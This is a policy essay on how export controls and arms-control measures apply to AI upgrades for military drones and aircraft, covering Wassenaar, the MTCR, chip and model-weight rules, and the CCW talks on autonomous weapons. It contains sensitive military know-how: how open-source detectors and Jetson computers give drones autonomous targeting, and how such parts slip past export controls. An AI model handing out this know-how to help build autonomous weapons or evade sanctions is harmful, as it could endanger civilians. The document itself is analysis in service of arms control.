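The main international agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine, keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own law and decides which sales to approve. China and Iran are not members. Any change to the lists needs the consent of every member, including Russia.

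On paper, the arrangement's munitions list already covers many upgrades. It includes software specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain a listed weapon, and software that lets unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. A program that turns a civilian quadcopter into an attack drone would seem to qualify, even though the quadcopter itself is not listed.

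Export controls don't cover a general object detector. Its developers didn't design it for a weapon, so the munitions list doesn't apply. The dual-use list exempts software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may pass on. Software under a copyright licence can still qualify.

American law has a similar gap. The State Department licenses arms exports, including military software and technical data. The Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods and some less sensitive military items, but its rules don't apply to published software. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review, 2026) discusses this exception.

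A Russian developer can download, without an export licence, YOLOv5, the open-source detector reportedly used in Russia's V2U drone, and train it on pictures of military trucks. The trained detector is probably military software, but it has never crossed a border in that form, so no foreign licensing office had a chance to stop it. CSIS reports that the makers of Ukraine's ZIR module similarly use ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that can fly a preloaded mission without a radio link.

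Closing the exemption would restrict software that people also use in farming, warehouses and driver assistance, and it would not retrieve the copies that developers already have. It would place a large and immediate burden on lawful users but hardly affect a competent military developer.

The rules are more effective at controlling unpublished software for a complicated weapon, such as the AI pilots that Helsing and Saab developed for the Gripen E, or the F-35's Block 4 code. A foreign air force can't write its own version in a few months, and sending it the files counts as an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that Commerce has long counted downloads from abroad as exports too. Commerce traditionally did not treat remote use of commercial or dual-use software on an American server as an export if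 the user received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

An AI model can also write controlled information. An article in Just Security argues that US rules already cover a missile guidance design whether an engineer or a model produced it, because the rules define controlled information by its purpose. That reading of the law seems right, but enforcing the rules this way would require the model's provider to recognise controlled information among millions of ordinary answers. The provider cannot check the answers at all if the model runs on the user's own computer.

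### What range and payload miss

The Missile Technology Control Regime, another voluntary agreement, has 35 members, including Russia but not China. It began in 1987 as an effort to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, which explains its thresholds. Members should nearly always refuse to export a missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. They judge systems with the same range but a smaller payload case by case.

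Most of the drones that received AI upgrades in Ukraine and Russia are far below these limits. The Molniya-2, for example, carries a few kilograms of explosive up to 80 km, and adding a computer that picks targets does not change its range or payload.

The thresholds also don't cover improvements in accuracy. Suppose a country owns 100 drones that hit their targets 20 percent of the time, and a software update raises the rate to 60 percent. The country can expect 60 hits instead of 20. To get 60 hits with the old software, it would have had to import 200 more drones, which the exporting government could have refused to license.

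Software can make Ukraine's long-range drones much more effective without extending their range. According to CSIS, they must cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide, and their routes often have more than 1,000 waypoints. A drone that can fly 1,250 km cannot use that range if it gets lost in the jamming. Some of the drones rely on visual navigation, much like Russia's Susanin module.

The regime's controls are stronger for large aircraft. Its annex covers some software for systems above the main threshold, including software that lets a converted crewed aircraft fly as a drone. This could include a future AI pilot for an F-16 with nobody on board. The regime doesn't cover crewed aircraft, so it wouldn't control an AI pilot that flies with a human in the cockpit, even if most of the code is the same.

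Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have also lost influence by refusing exports. In 2020 the United States stopped presuming that it would refuse to export drones that fly slower than 800 km/h, partly because China was selling armed drones to countries that Washington had turned down. The refusals had delayed those countries' purchases but not prevented them, and the buyers now had a Chinese supplier for later upgrades.

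### Small computers and data-centre chips

Anyone sending Russia a Jetson Orin, the small Nvidia computer in the V2U and the autonomous Molniya, needs an American licence, and US policy since 2022 has been to refuse one. The rule also applies outside the United States, so a dealer in a third country who ships a Jetson to Russia without one breaks American law. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan have drawn up a common list of the goods Russia's arms industry needs most, with processors and memory chips in the top tier.

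Enforcement depends heavily on sellers. They must check their customers and refuse a sale if they know, or have good reason to know, that the goods are going to Russia. Officials look for suspicious patterns in customs records and blacklist resellers. Since December 2023, the United States has also been able to penalise foreign banks that finance the trade. These measures make smuggling more expensive and risky, but a blacklisted reseller can set up a new company, and the next buyer may not know where the parts are going.

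A Jetson can also start its journey legally. American limits on chip sales to China depend mainly on a performance score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The main threshold in US export controls on AI chips is a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800. Nvidia's largest Jetson Orin performs about 138 trillion and scores about 1,100. These limits therefore don't stop an ordinary Chinese company from buying Jetsons for robots, and somebody can then resell them to Russia.

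Data-centre chips are easier to police because they are useful in large groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, closes much of the gap that Wiley describes. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a lot of computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million.

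That is about 760 H100s, which would draw more than 500 kilowatts before cooling. Investigators can look for the building, large electricity supply and technicians they need. Nearly 11,000 Jetsons would have the same combined score, but a drone maker would send each one to the front on a separate aircraft. Some American lawmakers have proposed making advanced chips report their location, but that wouldn't help with a V2U that carries no modem.

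The controls on large chips may have affected Russia more than the drone evidence suggests. CSIS reports that Russia plans to increase its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. If those figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, the target equals only about 1,000 H100s. Russia's national AI strategy acknowledges its limited access to advanced computing and concentrates on applying models that others have developed. Sanctions are probably one reason, though Russia also has less money and a smaller technology industry than the United States or China.

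It is better to think of sanctions on small computers as a tax. A Molniya drone initially cost about $300. If a Jetson costs $400, the autonomous version costs $700, and $1 million buys about 1,430 of them. If smuggling doubles the price of the Jetson, the same money buys about 910. Russia would have 36 percent fewer autonomous drones, which matters at the front, but it could still build them. It could also save the Jetsons for the most valuable missions and put simple homing on the other drones.

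Stricter licensing would affect Ukraine too. The Vector reconnaissance drone, made by the German company Quantum Systems, also uses a Jetson Orin, and Ukraine has more than 500 Vectors. A worldwide licence requirement would add paperwork for Quantum Systems, as well as for robot makers and universities. According to CSIS, China has already banned the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine. The ban encouraged Ukrainian companies to make more parts themselves, but it didn't prevent an enormous increase in drone production.

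### The rise and fall of the US rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set new limits on chips and introduced export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights).

The rule applied to models whose training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes several exemptions. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights to most destinations without a licence. Open weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open model. So each time somebody released a more powerful open model, the rule would control fewer closed ones.

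The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also extended the control on model weights to certain weights that foreign companies produced with American technology. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that a country could train a model on US-controlled hardware and escape the control on its weights by publishing them. The rule therefore gave partner countries a reason to develop open models, which are harder for anyone to control.

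Even without the exemption for open weights, the rule would have missed the models in the Chinese tenders. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about one-thirtieth of the threshold. The programs that guide small drones need far less. The rule was meant for the most powerful models, but most of the military upgrades so far have used much less capable ones.

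The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, although people often describe the announcement as its repeal. The November 2026 chip rule rescinded the earlier rule. Morrison Foerster notes that this removed 4E091, the control category for model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the rules on advanced chips made with American technology.

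As of late 2026, the United States has no general export control on model weights. Ordinary arms rules could still cover a model adapted for a particular weapon. The government can also tell an individual company that it needs a licence, as it did on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The ban extended to foreign employees of American companies and to cyber defenders in partner countries. The government lifted it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. For those 18 days, allied defenders lost access to tools they had been using, while anyone who had downloaded a DeepSeek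 model could keep using it.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer has not received the model's weights or code, so the developer may not have exported anything. The government could reply that a rival can use many answers to train a copy, but according to the essay that argument is weak, because the rules don't treat merely potential access to technology as a release.

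Tech Policy Press reports that some American officials have also suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American models, which prompted an industry campaign in defence of open weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over the alleged copying. Listing them would make it harder for them to buy American chips for their next models, but it wouldn't remove their current models from Chinese military servers.

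Licensing American open models would raise a free-speech question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. A licence could work only before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish, but thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious candidate.

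### Locks, data and updates

Suppliers can build some controls into the upgrade itself. CSIS found that an adversary can copy a Ukrainian drone's hardware within weeks, but encrypting the AI software "significantly slows" efforts to develop an equivalent. CSIS doesn't say how long the delay lasts or describe any attempt by Russian engineers to break the encryption. Its interviewees included the companies that make the modules, which would know a lot about their protection but also have a reason to praise it.

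An encrypted module stores its AI model scrambled and unscrambles it when the drone starts. The drone has to work without a network link, so the key must be on board. A careful manufacturer hides the key inside the processor and makes the processor run only software the manufacturer has signed. An engineer with a captured module may still be able to extract the key or read the unscrambled model from memory, but that takes time, equipment and skill.

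Engineers can also copy what the module does without breaking the encryption. They can show its camera thousands of images, record which objects it selects, and use the results to train their own model. Or they can start with open-source software instead, as Russian developers did. Encryption delays copying but not independent development, which seems to have been the more important route in this war.

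Locks can keep the enemy from using a captured drone. VGI-9, one of Ukraine's most widely used targeting systems, requires a PIN before each mission, so a soldier who captures the drone without the PIN can't use its targeting function. A manufacturer could go further and make each targeting module work with only one drone. That would stop Russian units from moving captured modules to their own aircraft, but it would also stop Ukrainian crews from reusing a good module from a broken drone. Companies like ZIR have little reason to add this restriction, since their modules sell partly because they fit many different drones.

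Another drawback of encryption is that a well-protected module would be much harder to investigate. Ukrainian officials could read which objects the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia would attack because Russia had not encrypted the weapon's software.

Ukraine also restricts its training data. Approved developers can ask for footage that matches their drone's camera and usual altitude, then train a model inside the Defence Ministry's protected system. This lets companies benefit from the data without receiving the whole collection.

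This probably does little to slow Russia, which has plenty of its own combat footage. It matters more to armed forces at peace and to companies in other countries, though ZIR's use of open-source data shows that they have an alternative. A company that gets access also keeps the model it trained when it leaves, and that model contains some of what can be learned from the data.

Controlling new data may be more useful than guarding old data, because both sides keep changing their decoys and camouflage. The team behind Ukraine's Zvook network, which listens for approaching drones and missiles, needs only about a week after a new weapon appears to collect enough recordings to retrain its model. It then updates the listening stations remotely. A foreign customer that bought such a network and lost access to the updates would still detect familiar weapons but might miss the newest ones.

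The United States has similar leverage over F-35 owners through the jet's data files. Withholding updates to them would hurt a country at war much sooner than one at peace, because the threats it faces change faster. Customers know about this leverage, and those with enough money and engineers may negotiate the right to make their own changes, as Israel did.

### Whom the controls slow

Nobody has measured the delay from most of these controls, so the estimates in the table rest partly on inference from the cases.

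| Control | Who is slowed most | Likely delay | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for unpublished military software | States that buy complex weapons | As long as the supplier refuses, or until they build their own | Allied customers may wait for approval of each version |
| Missile regime | Buyers of large drones and missiles | Possibly years without another supplier; none for most small-drone upgrades | Lost sales and influence |
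| Ban on small computers for Russia | Makers of drones that choose their own targets | Higher prices and interruptions, but no lasting cut-off so far | Customer checks for robot makers and dealers |
| Limits on data-centre chips | Developers of large models | Unmeasured; probably longer than for small chips | Licences for companies in friendly countries |
| Controls on closed or hosted models | Foreign users without a good substitute | Until they switch models | Allies can lose access overnight |
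| Encryption and PINs | Soldiers and engineers with captured modules | Longer than the weeks needed to copy hardware; upper limit unknown | Harder repairs and investigations |
| Restricted training data | Countries without recent combat footage | Until they collect their own | Smaller companies may not get approval |

Supporters of strict controls can reasonably say that even a temporary delay is valuable. At its 2025 rate, Ukraine builds more than a million FPV drones every three months, so if an upgrade arrives three months late, more than a million drones are built without it. Controls can also add up. A Russian manufacturer that pays double for computers, works with old data and can't copy its opponent's software could probably solve any one of these problems, but it has to deal with all three.

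The case against export controls is that capable adversaries find substitutes, while everyone else is left with the compliance work. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that US export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. A more moderate article in Just Security (August 2026) accepts that controls impose costs and delays in areas such as chipmaking equipment, but says they can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

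US policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of certain advanced chips to China. Ten months later the government restricted Chinese companies' access to similar chips in foreign data centres. These changes make it hard for companies and allies to plan, though there may be a good argument for allowing sales of chips the government can count while limiting access to those it can't see.

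The November rule also introduced a licence requirement for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because somebody might divert them. American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, but local companies are not. Brazil and Thailand have both ordered the Gripen E. If either wanted to retrain an AI pilot in its own data centre, it might need Washington's permission to buy the chips, even though the aircraft is Swedish.

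The evidence favours strict controls on data-centre chips and unpublished military software, because buyers have few substitutes and often need the supplier again. The evidence for controlling published models is much weaker, and a licence would mostly burden people who obey it. The evidence for controlling small computers, such as the Jetson, falls in between. Pursuing the resellers who move them in bulk is worthwhile because it raises Russia's costs, but licensing every Jetson would heavily burden lawful buyers to stop a few thousand modules a month.

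## Arms control when an upgraded weapon looks unchanged

Arms control requires a way to check that states keep to the limits they accept, and AI upgrades make checking very hard. Two Molniya drones can look identical on the launcher although only one can choose its own target, and two Gripen E fighters may differ only in their software. Even if inspectors could read the software, they would learn only which version was installed that day, because a technician can load a new one in minutes.

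Inspection works much better for hardware. Suppose a state owns 10,000 drones of one model and has secretly put a banned computer in 1 percent of them. If inspectors open n drones at random, their chance of finding at least one such computer is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ

so 300 checks would expose the state 95 percent of the time. That result stays useful for a while, since somebody has to open each drone to change its computer. A check of the software could be out of date before the inspectors reached the airport.

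In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at a US national laboratory, recall that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two had different warhead arrangements, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no comparable test. Researchers can study a neural network's inner workings, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. This is a strong objection to any treaty that depends on predicting what a network will do. A treaty could require inspectors to verify less, such as whether a drone has a computer able to recognise targets at all.

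### How SALT II counted hidden warheads

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both replacing single warheads on their missiles with several that could each hit a different target. Satellites could count missile silos but couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried. The SALT II treaty of 1979 therefore set a rule that once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if it carried only one.

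The treaty treated launchers in a similar way. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, 180 silos looked much alike, but some held an older missile without such warheads. The Soviet Union agreed to count all 180, giving up part of its allowance, because the Americans couldn't tell the silos apart.

This worked because each side could watch the other's tests. Radar can follow several warheads as they separate, and the other side can intercept the measurements that a test missile radios to its engineers. SALT II banned encrypting those signals when that would impede verification. A country could have cheated by deploying the warheads without testing them, but few generals would rely on an untested nuclear missile.

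For some bombers, the treaty required "functionally related observable differences", visible features that show whether an aircraft can do a particular job, such as launching long-range cruise missiles. The US Air Force also added curved fairings to the wings of the B-52Gs that carried these missiles, so that the Soviet Union could identify them by satellite.

SALT II never formally entered into force, although both countries largely kept to its limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986.

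### A type rule for the Molniya

A similar rule for AI might count every Molniya as an autonomous weapon once a state has tested or used one that selects its own targets. Inspectors would no longer need to know which program each drone carried.

Autonomy is hard to detect by observing weapons tests. From a distance, a drone that picks out a truck by itself looks much like one flown by a pilot, and its developers can do most of the work in a simulator. Ukraine learned about the autonomous Molniya from wreckage and unencrypted code, which a rival would not have in peacetime.

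Defining the type is also hard. SALT II distinguished new missiles from old ones partly by whether their size or weight differed by more than 5 percent. Changing a missile that much takes years, but the builders of a foam and plywood drone could change their drone that much in days and declare a new type. A rule based on the computer instead of the airframe would be harder to dodge, since Russia put the V2U's arrangement of camera and computer into the Molniya. But it would also cover drones that use the same computer only to navigate.

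The number of weapons also makes arms control harder. SALT II allowed each side 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. Russia reportedly launched nearly twice that many Molniya-2 drones in a single month of 2025. A limit on stockpiles would do little to constrain a weapon that an army uses up within weeks, so a treaty would have to limit production, and inspectors would have to find workshops as well as silos.

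A type rule also gives a state good reason not to test the first autonomous drone of a type, because the whole fleet would count as autonomous from then on. After that test, the rule gives it no reason to avoid upgrading the rest. Russia has already passed that point with the Molniya.

Requiring upgraded weapons to look different from the originals wouldn't help much. The autonomous Molniyas had no control antenna, but Russia could hide that difference by adding a dummy antenna for a few dollars. The converted F-16 is a better candidate for such a rule because its AI kit includes an automatic throttle that an inspector could find, but a Gripen E with an AI pilot has nothing extra to see.

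A type rule looks more practical for large uncrewed jets, which are expensive, few and hard to test in secret. Since their makers intend nearly all of them to fly with AI, applying the rule would mean counting aircraft, which governments know how to do.

Diplomats have come closer to a type rule than they may have intended. In September 2026 they agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description depends on what a system "is capable of doing" and not on its purpose or main function. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore counts even if its crew usually flies it by hand.

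The chair also distinguished between cases where soldiers choose a particular formation to attack and cases where the machine selects targets within a category. A Molniya set to find propane tanks would fall in the second group and count as autonomous, while a Ukrainian drone homing on a vehicle its pilot has marked probably would not.

He did not say whether a drone counts as "capable" if it has the right computer but not yet the program. If it does, the description covers a great many ordinary drones, and if it doesn't, a state could avoid the description by keeping the program on a memory stick until war began.

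### When a modified weapon needs a new review

National legal reviews are supposed to catch some of what inspectors can't. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Russia, Ukraine, China and Sweden are members. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own rules.

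Article 36 doesn't specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has long advised states to review any modification that alters a weapon's function. Each state carries out its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them, so other governments can't verify even a careful review.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before fielding. Software changes require new tests, and substantial changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets can require a new senior review. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt from senior review. An update that let a homing drone choose its own targets should therefore go to senior officials,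 while one that improved its tracking would normally need only testing.

The directive is under revision. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report based on the Washington Post. The government had not published the new version by late September.

Diplomats have tried to set an international threshold for reviewing modified weapons. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's expert group, called for a review of modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked for "significant" to be removed. The experts never settled the point. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*,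 an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, shows that the United States and France both listed reviews of modified systems as unresolved.

Reviewing every change would overwhelm the lawyers. If developers updated each of Ukraine's 70 or so AI and computer vision systems weekly, the country would need about 3,640 reviews a year, or ten a day. Many reviewers would start approving updates without reading them.

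But the amount of code that changes is a poor guide to how dangerous an upgrade is. A complete rewrite of a drone's navigation software might not endanger anyone new, while changing one number in its targeting software could. Suppose the drone attacks any object to which its detector assigns a confidence score above a set value. A developer lowers that value, and the share of civilian vehicles the software mistakes for military ones rises from 0.1 to 2 percent. On a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles, the expected number of mistakes rises from one to 20.

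A workable threshold would depend on an update's effects. An update would need a legal review if it added a kind of target, removed a human decision, let the weapon search for longer or over a wider area, or caused more mistakes on a fixed set of test images. Other updates could go out the same day. The weakness is that test images go out of date as the war changes, which Ukraine's Avengers team found with its roadside footage. A drone with unchanged software may even need a new review if civilians start driving a vehicle that it mistakes for a military one.

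### The talks on a treaty

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC renewed their call for binding rules in August 2026, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. A week later, the CCW's expert group held its last meeting under a three-year mandate to settle the elements of a possible agreement.

It adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, but only after heavy cuts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. Xinhua's account of the same investigation says the words "predictable" and "reliable" were also cut. The two countries each brought roughly ten lawyers to the closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up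 with the edits. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations".

In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions are not binding, and voting for one does not commit a state to signing a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted only 66 of the CCW's 128 members as ready to negotiate. By the November review conference, it counted 98 states under a looser standard that included those merely open to negotiating a binding agreement.

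The CCW works by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough. The table shows where some of the main governments stood that autumn.

| Government | What it wanted | Its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding protocol | The laws of war were not written for automated targeting |
| South Africa, Switzerland | Negotiations within the CCW | More discussion alone would waste ten years' progress |
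| France | Preferably negotiations, but any mandate that all could accept | Experts still had legal and technical gaps to fill |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone | It gave little detail |
| India | More structured discussion | Rules should not stigmatise or impede new technology |
| Türkiye | A non-binding framework | States have different legal obligations |
| United States | Voluntary norms and more expert work | States should first clarify how existing law applies |
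| Russia | Further discussion without new restrictions | Existing law is enough, and these weapons may reduce harm |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the review conference in Geneva, though Løvold clearly favours a treaty. Early in the week, most states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Its supporters then made concessions in successive drafts, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3.30 a.m. they were gone.

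JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The experts now have a deadline and an agreed description to work from, but they had most of that before the conference, and any member can still block a binding text in 2028.

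Reports differ on who was to blame for the softer outcome. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to Russian opposition, while JURIST names both Russia and the United States. Løvold's account of the last night suggests that Russia decided the final wording, but the United States had argued for voluntary norms throughout.

Voluntary norms also lack broad support. At the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration. The United States and China did not endorse it.

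Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now negotiate outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and both treaties reduced the use of these weapons among their members. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same problem. South Africa, which wants negotiations, has warned against moving them out of the CCW.

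### Limits on possession and limits on use

The December 2025 draft contained both kinds of limit. States were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They were also to restrict their use of other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself.

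The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters, probably the one that limited possession, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Armenia regretted that the revised text didn't address transfers.

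That paragraph would have banned very little. Almost any autonomous drone can be used lawfully somewhere, such as against a column of tanks in an empty desert, so a government could nearly always argue that its drones were allowed. A broader ban on possession would have more effect, but compliance would be hard to verify.

A limit on use doesn't require anyone to know what is inside every drone in a warehouse. It can also be quite precise. If a drone flying at 80 km/h had to shut itself down after searching for one minute, it could travel only about 1.3 km from where the search began. The December draft also called for weapons that could be deactivated in time or that would disable or destroy themselves. A V2U without a modem can't receive an order to stop, but a timer could still end its search.

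Investigators can check whether a limit on use was obeyed only after an attack. They need to recover readable data from the wreckage, and encryption would hide the timer along with everything else. A government could also say that an operator had picked the target, and outsiders often couldn't prove otherwise.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states keep stockpiles. The main armies in Europe hardly used gas against each other in the Second World War, partly because they feared retaliation. Iraq, which had joined the protocol, used it extensively against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then banned possession and set up inspections, and its members have destroyed their declared stocks. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than AI upgrades, though, because inspectors can take a sample of a chemical and a stockpile doesn't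 change its nature overnight.

Limits on use seem the more realistic choice for AI upgrades. They probably won't be reliable between armies already at war, because a side that obeyed them while the other cheated would lose a way to counter jamming. They could be more effective with armed forces whose own lawyers, courts and allies expect them to follow the rules.

### Rules on targets

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that have people as their target profile or that people trigger by their presence. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk serious violations, such as killing wounded or surrendering soldiers. Armed groups or police forces might also acquire these weapons.

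Its other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, which stays military, a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target by carrying troops may have gone back to its normal route by the time a drone finds it. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the negotiators had removed it by August 2026.

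These rules are more practical than general demands for human control, because investigators can sometimes find out which kinds of object a drone was programmed to find. A drone set to attack propane tanks at a petrol station would break the second rule, and officials who could read its code could show this without judging how much control its operators had.

Armies would object that the ICRC's rules exclude many of the targets they need to hit. Infantry and civilian-type trucks full of ammunition are common targets in Ukraine. A drone crew could still attack them under the rules, but a person would have to select the target, which jamming prevents. The rules also wouldn't save a tank crew trying to surrender, since the drone would detect only the tank.

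Software also makes a ban on targeting people harder to define. The standard version of YOLOv5, the V2U's reported detector, already recognises people, cars and buses, but a developer has to train it to recognise tanks. Nearly any drone that uses it can therefore detect people, so the rule has to depend on what the weapon is set to attack. That setting may be one line in a file that a soldier can change before launch. The ICRC's wording partly addresses this by covering both how a weapon is designed and how it is used.

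### Update logs and test notifications

Governments could make software changes easier to trace by logging every version they load onto a weapon. To keep the code secret, the log could record only each version's hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. A state would deposit the hash of each approved version with a trusted third party. After a disputed attack, investigators could calculate the hash of the software in the wreckage and check whether it matched one of the deposited hashes.

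Recording a hash of each software version would deal with one of the more serious objections to inspection. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, and a hash contains neither. The number of entries would also be manageable, because a thousand drones running the same version would share one.

A match with the log would show only that the state had approved the version, not that it was lawful or safe. A government planning to cheat could keep a second version off the log and load it when war began. Many drones also destroy their memory when they explode. Logs would therefore be most useful to forces that want to find out what went wrong, or to show an ally that an update is the one it tested.

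States could also announce tests in advance. SALT II required notice of certain missile launches, mainly so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. If states gave similar notice for autonomous weapons, rivals would know that a type was about to gain a new ability, which they need to know to apply a type rule.

Advance notice of tests would miss the work done in simulators, where AI agents like Helsing's do most of their learning. Russia has also tested autonomous drones on the battlefield, and it isn't going to warn Ukraine first. Governments would also worry that giving notice would tell an enemy what countermeasures to prepare. The idea suits large uncrewed aircraft much better, since their test flights need closed airspace and attract attention anyway.

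Fujimoto and Benz distinguish confidence-building measures from agreed limits because these measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation. The talks may be able to make progress soonest on such measures. At the preparatory meeting, the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons, and India wanted a forum for sharing national practice. A state could begin by disclosing which kinds of update it sends for legal review, without revealing the software.
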